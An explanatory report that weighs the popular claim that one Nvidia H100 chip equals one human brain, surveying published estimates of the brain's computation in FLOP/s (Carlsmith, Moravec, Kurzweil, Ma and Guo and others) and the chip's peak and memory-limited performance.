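# The claim that one AI chip equals one human brain, and why it is disputed

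## What the claim says and what would have to be true

People who claim that one AI chip equals one human brain now commonly argue that a brain does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, that Nvidia's H100 chip does about the same, and that the two are therefore equal. Some also predict that, because computing power grows exponentially, machines will soon surpass people in intelligence and bring on a singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or control technological change.

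The numerical half of the claim appears in an online post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. The post puts the brain at around 10¹⁵ operations a second, calls that "on par with" the H100, and notes that the brain draws 20 watts against the chip's 700. It uses the comparison to argue that present AI models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and it does not predict a singularity.

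The idea predates the chip. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) forecast that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar estimates and in 2005 dated the singularity to 2045. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, expected a single chip to have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within three decades. Among the critics, Dettmers (2015) reviewed such predictions and estimated the brain's computing power to be a million times higher than 10¹⁵, while the psychologist Steven Pinker and Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore have both disputed that a singularity is coming. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes the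 hardware comparison seriously but does not conclude from it that one chip equals one brain.

### Terms and units

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which are programs that mostly multiply and add numbers in large tables. The H100, which dates from 2022, is the usual example in this debate.

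A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. NVIDIA advertises one version of the H100 for language models of up to 70 billion parameters. Training means running the network on data over and over and adjusting the parameters, while inference means running the finished model. Training takes much more computation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games, whereas a finished copy only has to play the current game. The claim about chips and brains concerns whether one chip could run inference for a system as able as a person, if such a system already existed.

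A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which are cells that send electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes affect other cells at connections called synapses. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or several thousand for each neuron. Synapses differ in strength, and this strength is the nearest thing in a brain to a parameter. A brain estimate is a figure in FLOP/s for the computation thought sufficient to do what a human brain does. It usually comes from counting the spikes that arrive at synapses and allowing some number of operations for each.

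The small raised number in 10¹⁵ counts zeros, so 10¹⁵ is a million billion. To multiply powers of ten, one adds the raised numbers, so 8 × 10⁹ people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Figures that look close can therefore be far apart. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for a brain. A chip that delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would equal 100 brains at the low end of that range and a hundredth of a brain at the high end.

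A doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, or roughly a thousand. Moravec estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War and every year by the late 1990s. A thousandfold gain takes twenty years at the slower rate and ten at the faster.

With this kind of growth, a large error in the target moves the forecast date surprisingly little. If a brain turns out to need 100 times more computation than expected, the match is delayed by about 13 years at a two-year doubling time and by less than seven at a one-year doubling time. Son used 30 billion as the number of neurons in a brain, about a third of the usual figure, and according to Inverse he was not worried about getting it exactly right. At a two-year doubling time, that error delays the match by about three years. But growth makes up only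 for errors in the size of the target, and does not help if operations per second are the wrong thing to measure.

### The argument in four premises

To get from a chip's data sheet to a singularity, the argument needs four premises:

1. A number of operations per second captures the work a brain does.
2. One chip delivers that number, or will by a date that trends predict.
3. Equal capacity gives equal intelligence.
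4. Machines of equal intelligence that keep improving exponentially bring a singularity.

Premise 1 sets the target. Carlsmith assumes only that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain performs, and he asks how many FLOP/s would be enough. This does not require the brain to do arithmetic. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and producing within a week a review as good as an average referee's. The definition does not cover consciousness.

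Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a person who wants to build a brick bridge and can study only a steel one. With some effort, that person can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job. But the number of bricks the steel bridge "equals" has no definite answer until somebody says what the comparison is for. The same is true of brains. A machine that had to work the way a brain does would need a different number of operations from one that only had to match its results, and a cleverer design might need far fewer. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. That is a weaker statement than "the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s", but people who make the popular claim tend to treat the two as the same.

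Premise 2 adds a fact about hardware. It is the easiest premise to check, because chip makers publish their figures, and it is the strongest part of the claim. Carlsmith judged that computers already on sale when he wrote were powerful enough to meet the estimates he found most plausible. His figures assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, and he warns against concluding from a FLOP/s figure alone that a particular computer could do a person's work. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) goes further, giving 75 percent odds that one gaming computer with a single Nvidia graphics chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming that somebody knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it efficient.

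Premise 3 is the step from capacity to ability, which Son has made. He said the number of neurons in the brain has not changed for thousands of years, while the number of transistors (the tiny switches on a chip) will grow a millionfold in thirty years. Fanatical Futurist (2017) quoted him as saying that "if you have a million times more binary systems," the machines will be smarter than people. This argument is only about quantity and leaves out what the transistors would be doing.

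Moravec's argument for the step was historical. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the computers available to AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second, and the field made little progress. When that power began to double yearly in the 1990s, machines started to read text, recognize speech and drive across country. On this account, better hardware leads to better software. In the commentary on his paper (Moravec and Hanson, 1998), Robin Hanson challenged this view by asking whether, if the power of the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. Few people would expect that to work, which suggests that the researchers' ideas matter too.

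Premise 4 adds feedback. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every person at intellectual work could design still better machines. Equality with one brain falls well short of Good's condition. A chip that matched one person would add one more mind to a world of eight billion. Moravec asked why anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of actual humans were available for less. He therefore tied his forecast to the date when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000. Premise 4 depends as much on the price and number of the machines, and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, as it does on their equality with a person.

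A person can accept the first two premises and reject the others. Carlsmith comes close to doing so. He writes that even if his best guesses are right, it does not follow that AI systems as capable as the brain will arrive soon, because creating the software might be extremely hard and training it takes far more computation than running it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* expresses confidence that a gaming computer is powerful enough, but also expresses considerable confidence that an AI able to do science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann needs important new ideas. Someone who thinks a brain is worth a thousand chips can still consistently expect a singularity, since a large data center holds many thousands of chips. The claim that one chip equals one brain is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the conclusion.

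### Four meanings of "equal to a brain"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "equal", which can refer to parts, operations, output or abilities.

Son compares the number of transistors in a chip with the number of neurons in a human brain. In 2017 he told an audience in Barcelona that the "brain cells" in chips would outnumber the brain's neurons the following year (Fortune, 2017), and his slides from two years earlier show that these cells are transistors (SoftBank, 2015). He justified the comparison by saying that neurons and transistors both work by switching on and off. The result depends heavily on which part of the brain one counts. Thirty billion transistors match Son's figure for neurons, but the brain has somewhere between 3,000 and 30,000 times as many synapses. City AM's *Have we crossed the AI event horizon?* compares the parameters of language models with synapses instead,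 and puts GPT-4 at about the level of a honeybee. It also warns that a comparison of size ignores how neurons and synapses strengthen, weaken and form new connections with experience.

The H100 version of the claim is about operations: a rate in FLOP/s on each side, whatever the parts are.

Equality of output means that a chip and a person do the same amount of work in the same time. This report calls this measure analytical throughput, the amount of information a system processes or of analytical output it produces per unit of time. How computers compare with people on this measure varies enormously with the task. One commenter on the post about clock speeds estimated that a language model writes about twenty times faster than a quick typist, but that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do.

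Equality of abilities is the most demanding sense of the claim and the one that matters for general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape and computers as a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. A machine can be far better than humans at the lowland tasks and have no competence at the higher ones.

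The four meanings can give different results for the same comparison. Suppose a pocket calculator and a person with pencil and paper both divide 48,217 by 367. The calculator is far ahead on output, because it displays the answer at once and the person needs perhaps a minute. The person's brain is far ahead on parts, with 86 billion neurons against some thousands of transistors. It is also far ahead on operations, because at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it performs the equivalent of 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in that minute, although the division itself counts as one FLOP. The person is far ahead on abilities too, since the calculator only does arithmetic and the person can also explain the purpose of the division.

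*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares two ways a laptop can multiply two numbers. It can multiply them directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, while the simulated chip multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. Copying a device part by part can take far more operations than doing the device's job, and nobody yet knows how much of a brain's activity a machine would have to copy.

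Moravec rated the brain both ways in his paper. He put a person's capacity for general-purpose calculation at under one instruction per second, and estimated that a computer would need 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match the brain's overall performance. The figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred trillion, but they are compatible because the first is how fast a person can do a computer's kind of work, while the second is the speed a computer would need to do everything the brain does.

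## How much computation a human brain performs

### Counting parts

The crudest way to measure a brain's capacity is to count its cells. Masayoshi Son did this in a June 2010 presentation in Tokyo, described by Quartz, where he predicted that by 2018 a single chip would hold more transistors than a brain has cells. He told the audience that humans have 30 billion times as many brain cells as an amoeba, and that in a hundred years the gap between one chip and a person would be wider than the gap between a person and an amoeba. SoftBank's 2015 slides listed 3 billion transistors for 2010 and projected 30 billion for 2018 and 3 quadrillion for 2040. Son repeated the forecast in a 2017 speech in Barcelona and, according to Fortune, said it was why he had spent $32 billion on the chip designer ARM.

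Son's figure for neurons was too low, but the error hardly matters to the argument. Large chips have since passed 86 billion transistors too, and 3 quadrillion would exceed even the usual upper estimate for synapses. Comparing the counts fails because the parts do different things at different speeds, even if both switch on and off. A transistor is only a switch, and a chip needs a series of logic steps, each using several switches, to carry out one FLOP. A neuron fires depending on the combined effect of signals from thousands of synapses, so in that respect it does far more than a transistor. But the chip is faster. Ma and Guo (2025) note in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* that AI hardware runs at several gigahertz, or billions of cycles a second, while neurons signal on a scale of milliseconds.

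Such a count can predict little, as attempts to simulate a small worm show. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, and biologists have had a map of those connections since 1986. Any modern chip has far more transistors than that. Yet Carlsmith (2020) reported in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

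### A budget that is large enough

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the brain's computation. Each was meant to find a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, not necessarily the minimum. If the old bridge in his analogy contained 100,000 bricks, a builder would know that 100,000 are enough for a similar bridge, but not how many fewer a better design would need. The brain is likewise only one working example, and it evolved under tight limits on volume and energy without ever being redesigned from scratch.

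Carlsmith warns that little of his evidence is conclusive. He trained in philosophy, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean toward low figures. The larger problem is that neuroscientists cannot record all the inputs to a single neuron in a living brain and do not know what task most circuits perform, which makes it hard to say whether a model of a circuit is good enough. Better recordings alone might not solve this. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

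### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which means working out how much computation it would take to model the brain's own signaling. A simulation of everything in a brain would be enormously expensive, so the result depends on what one leaves out. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The total then has three terms:

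Total (in FLOP/s) = standard neuron signaling + learning + all other signaling

Standard neuron signaling covers what happens when a spike reaches a synapse and what determines whether the receiving neuron fires. The computation for the synapses, in FLOP per second, is the number of synapses times the average number of spikes that reach each one per second, times the FLOP needed for each arrival.

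A number of published brain estimates assume that neurons fire about 100 times a second on average. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these rates may be too high, because existing methods tend to pick out active cells; on one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are almost silent. Spikes also use energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. In 2003 Lennie used that supply to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He calculated that at 1.8 spikes a second the neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith relies mainly on this evidence and adopts a range of 0.1 to 1. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that gives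 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

In the simplest model, each spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent this with one addition, which takes one FLOP. The numbers don't need to be very precise. Estimates of the information in a synapse's strength range from less than one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, compared with the 32 bits used in a standard FLOP.

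Real synapses are messier than this. Chance partly determines whether a spike releases any chemical signal at all, and the effect on the receiving cell builds up and fades instead of arriving in one jump. In an estimate of 2010, Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that rise and fall. Carlsmith uses 100 as his upper figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for whatever else the simple model omits. The arithmetic at the two ends is:

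- 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low and high ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000. The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of 10, and the computation per spike accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

Neurons add roughly as much computation as synapses in this model, although synapses outnumber them by thousands to one. A synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, whereas many models of a neuron update its state a thousand times a second or more. According to figures from Izhikevich, a simple "integrate-and-fire" model, in which inputs accumulate until they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the flow of charged particles into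 and out of the cell, takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as the upper figure for synapses. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary.

### The branches of a neuron

Most of the uncertainty about how much computation a neuron's firing involves concerns dendrites, the branches on which the neuron receives its inputs. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In real neurons, inputs on the same branch can interact, and branches can produce their own spikes. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

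Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to think that computation in dendrites adds little to the total. If a neuron's 1,000 inputs all go straight to the cell body, modeling it takes 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, such as a threshold. Carlsmith allows 10 FLOP for that step, which makes 1,010 FLOP in all. Suppose instead that the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up its 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before passing the result on. The total rises only to 1,120 FLOP, although the neuron can now distinguish input patterns that it could not before. Since dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron cannot have more of these steps than it has inputs, so under these assumptions the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

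Carlsmith himself points out a gap in this argument. The argument compares the branches with a model that processes every input at every moment, whereas his own estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. If a model had to recalculate each branch every millisecond, a hundred or a thousand extra steps per neuron could multiply his estimate by the same factor.

Evidence for a higher figure came in 2020, when Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers of 128 channels. Carlsmith calculates that running it takes about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range. Nearly all the difficulty came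 from the neuron's NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed their effects from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith does not treat this as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound and think a smaller network could probably do the same job. They also tried to predict the neuron's exact voltage and the timing of every spike, and nobody knows whether the brain depends on that much precision. More generally, predicting a system may take more computation than the system itself can perform, as when a supercomputer is used to predict a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would meet this objection: teaching a living cortical neuron to do something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy,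 was very skeptical that a single neuron could learn this. If one did, it would be strong evidence against simple models of the neuron.

The other two terms in the sum, learning and signaling by means other than spikes, are less well understood. Learning changes the strength of synapses and the behavior of neurons, and in some models these changes require constant calculation. But many of them happen slowly, so a computer would not have to update them as often as it updates spikes. Brains also use hormone-like chemicals that spread between cells, direct electrical connections, electric fields and signals from non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith accepts that some of these may be important to how a brain works, but he doubts that they would add much to the total, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly involved in performing tasks than ordinary spikes.

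Carlsmith's range of 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s could also be too high. Many neurons may do nearly the same thing as their neighbors, in which case a model could represent a group of them at once. The same counting method can overestimate the capacity of man-made machines, whose true capacity is known. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower range more convincing than those for a higher one, though he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

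### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, estimates the brain's computation without modeling neurons. Researchers find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computation the computer uses, and scale that amount up to the whole brain. Moravec used this method to get his figure of 10¹⁴. He started with the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain through about a million nerve fibers.

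Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, finds that the brain exceeds the retina by a factor of a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's estimate by this factor gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain.

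The retina does more than Moravec assumed, including anticipating motion, adjusting to different lighting and signaling when an expected stimulus fails to appear. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells fire in response to images. Running such networks for all million cells would take roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain in the same way gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

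This gap comes from two different ideas of what it means to replace a retina. Moravec chose a task and calculated how much computation it takes to do it well. The networks reproduce the recorded behavior of cells, including behavior with no known purpose, and their design may use far more computation than the task requires. Moravec's figure is probably too low for everything the retina does, and the networks' figure may be much too high. The retina is also not typical of the brain, since it is more specialized and changes less with experience than most of the rest.

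The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is a more typical part of the brain. A network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to sort an image into one of a thousand categories. People can recognize around ten images a second, and the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. Extending this to the whole brain requires guessing how much better people are than the network and how much of the brain the task uses. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching people would take 100 times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, which contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The task would then use between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the brain, and the estimate for the whole brain would be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

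Carlsmith calls these two guesses "very made-up," and other choices change the answer a lot. If recognition uses a tenth of the visual cortex and people are only ten times better than the network, the result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. If it uses 1 percent of the primary visual cortex, a smaller region, and people are a thousand times better, the result is 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He treats this as only weak evidence that the range he got by counting spikes is not far too low, because only fairly extreme guesses give results much above 10¹⁷.

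### Limits from energy and communication

Some kinds of computation require a minimum amount of energy. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information uses at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it could erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits each second if it used all its energy to erase them with perfect efficiency.

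Ordinary computers erase bits when they do arithmetic, and erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy. If every FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That limit falls to about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with the multiplier circuits engineers now use.

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but this may not limit the FLOP/s a computer would need to match it, because the brain may not work by anything that resembles a FLOP. In theory, a system can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits, and an ordinary computer might need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to copy its results. Several experts whom Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP a computer would need to match it. He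 thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, partly because he defers to these experts and partly because his other methods give lower numbers.

The last of the four methods estimates computation from communication. A processor has to wait if data doesn't reach it in time, so an efficient machine tends to have communication and arithmetic capacity in proportion. The research group AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow links through a large random network. If each spike through a synapse counts as following one link, the brain performs about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had around 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

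The result depends as much on supercomputers as on brains. Supercomputer designers chose how much arithmetic to provide for each unit of communication, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in the brain. Christiano made a similar comparison with one AI chip, Nvidia's V100, and judged the brain's capacity for communication to be no better than the chip's. That would suggest a much lower figure, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation and gives them little weight.

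Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. These are statements of personal confidence, and someone could agree with both and still think there was a one in three chance that the task requires 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or more.

### Why other estimates differ

Most published estimates of the brain's computation use the same multiplication that Carlsmith applies to synapses. Ralph Merkle did it in 1989, Nick Bostrom in 1998, Ray Kurzweil in 2005 and Max Tegmark in 2017, and Ma and Guo apply a version of it. Comparing their inputs makes it easier to see where their answers differ.

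| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | about 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | about 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Ma and Guo | about 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 1,000–2,000 | about 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶–1.72 × 10¹⁸ |

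Most of the disagreement comes from the firing rates, which differ by a factor of up to 20,000, while the numbers of synapses differ by a factor of ten at most. Kurzweil's rate of 200 per second comes from the five milliseconds that a connection needs before it can act again, so his estimate is of what the brain could do if every connection worked at full speed all the time. The agreement between several of these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Carlsmith observes, they all depend on one approach. If that approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

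Ma and Guo take the full-speed assumption further than anyone else in the table. They assume that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate a neuron's recovery time allows, and that each spike counts as 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP because a neuron has about that many synapses. At one spike a second, their formula would give 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. Their rate is also hard to reconcile with the body's energy supply. They cite Lennie's 2003 paper for the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication, but Lennie calculated in the same paper that even 13 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole body uses.

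Ma and Guo reach a still higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, by a separate method. They estimate how much information the brain could store in repeating patterns of spikes, then how much of that memory it could process per second. The number of possible patterns depends on the smallest difference in timing that makes two patterns distinct. They set this difference to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they treat as the smallest interval that physics allows. There is no evidence that neurons can distinguish such short intervals. Ma and Guo acknowledge that the biological limit is unknown, and their simulations advance in steps of a hundredth of a millisecond.

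They defend the number with Landauer's principle. They calculate that 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would require at least 2.37 watts, close to the 3 watts available, and conclude that evolution has brought the brain to 79 percent of perfect efficiency. The calculation shows that their figure is consistent with Landauer's principle, but not that it is right, because every smaller estimate would be consistent with it too.

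Dettmers reached about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015 by counting possible computations inside dendrites and other parts of the neuron, and the network of Beniaguev and colleagues implies a similar total for a similar reason. Treating a neuron as a small computer gives a much larger number than treating it as an adding machine with a threshold. Kurzweil gave both kinds of estimate in one book, a count of 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and an upper estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations a second for a simulation faithful to an individual personality. The higher figure allows 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions in the dendrites. He also used the functional method, which gave 10¹⁴ from work on how the brain locates sounds and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. In a 2012 book he again arrived at 10¹⁴, based on the computation needed to imitate what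 he called pattern recognizers in the cortex.

The estimate rises with the level of detail simulated. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if a model tracked only the average activity of groups of neurons, and 10⁴³ if it tracked the random behavior of single molecules. Attendees at a workshop on brain simulation thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between individual spikes, at 10¹⁸, and the cell's chemistry, at 10²⁵, though Carlsmith notes that they chose to attend and so were not a random sample. The estimate also depends on how often the simulation updates. One that recalculates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and the total FLOP/s is that number multiplied by the operations per update.

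Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. Sharma gets the low end by counting only the spikes that cross synapses, and higher estimates by adding what happens in the dendrites and then the slower effects of chemicals and glia. Carlsmith, by contrast, expects chemicals and glia to add little. Sharma's low end is also the top of Carlsmith's range for spikes through synapses, before any allowance for complications. But Sharma needs only a rough unit for comparing the computing power of whole civilizations, so an error of a factor of ten either way matters little.

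Experts make many of these choices differently because they disagree about the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for a strong reason to add anything, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for a strong reason to leave anything out. Larson, who is in the second group, thinks one should plan for the worst case for now. Conclusive evidence is scarce in both directions, so people in each group tend to end up near where they began. In his own figures, Carlsmith tries to bet on what neuroscience will eventually show, rather than decide what a careful neuroscientist should assume today.

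### Whether the question has an answer

Estimates range from 10¹² to 10²¹ FLOP/s, excluding the molecular simulations, so one could object that there is no definite quantity to measure. Sharma writes that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer," because researchers disagree about which events in the brain count as operations. On this view, more data about neurons would not settle the question, because people would still have to choose what to count.

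Carlsmith largely agrees when the goal is a number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, and he considers four things such a number could mean. The first is the least computation that could do the brain's tasks by any method, which can't be determined from a single example. The second is the least computation that could do those tasks the way the brain does them. This requires deciding how close the resemblance must be, and a machine that copies spikes will need a very different number of FLOP/s from one that copies proteins. The third is the computation used by a system that engineers could realistically build or train, which depends on how training works as much as on brains. The fourth is the rating the brain would get if it were treated as a computer with published specifications, but Carlsmith thinks this either turns into one of the earlier meanings or raises new puzzles.

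A sufficient budget avoids these difficulties because it does not have to be unique. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything a brain can do, then so is 10¹⁶. Nobody knows whether some program running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do everything people can do, including reviewing a scientific paper as well as a typical referee, but the answer does not depend on whether one counts a spike as an operation.

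Such a budget can show that a machine has enough computing power to match a brain, but it can't show that a machine with less would fail. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is sufficient, then a machine that delivers it, with enough memory and fast enough access to that memory, can fall short of a person only because of its software. A machine that delivers 10¹⁴ might still match a person if its software is more efficient than the brain. How likely that is depends on how efficient the brain already is. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks the brain uses most of its resources and comes close to the best possible method, which would leave a machine little room to do the same work with less computation. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

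## What one chip can do beside a brain

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain if memory doesn't slow the chip down. But a program that copied the brain synapse by synapse would need far more memory, and much faster access to it, than one chip offers.

### The figures on the data sheet

NVIDIA rates the faster version of the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, where one TFLOPS is 10¹² FLOP/s. The chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and draws up to 700 watts. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the computing circuits, is 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second. A byte is eight bits, a gigabyte is 10⁹ bytes and a terabyte is 10¹² bytes.

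The usual figure of 10¹⁵ is about half the rate on the data sheet. The data sheet's rate applies only to networks with "sparsity," where two of every four parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Developers have to prune a network to fit this pattern. Without sparsity, the chip's peak is about 989 TFLOPS.

The rate also depends on precision, which is how many bits represent each number. Circuits for numbers with fewer bits are smaller, so more fit on a chip. The H100's listed peak is 67 TFLOPS at 64 bits, the precision many scientific simulations use, and 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity, about 59 times as much. If 8 bits are enough to model a synapse, as Carlsmith guesses, the most suitable figure for the H100 is its 8-bit peak without sparsity, about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

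All of these are peak rates, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic circuits never have to wait for data. An H100 can do about 295 operations at 16 bits in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it must use each byte hundreds of times to reach its peak. It can do this when it multiplies two large tables of numbers, because each entry in one table combines with a whole row or column of the other. But a language model writing for one user mostly multiplies a large table by a single list, so the chip fetches two bytes for each entry in the table and uses them in only one multiplication and one addition. At that ratio the H100 sustains about 3.35 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak.

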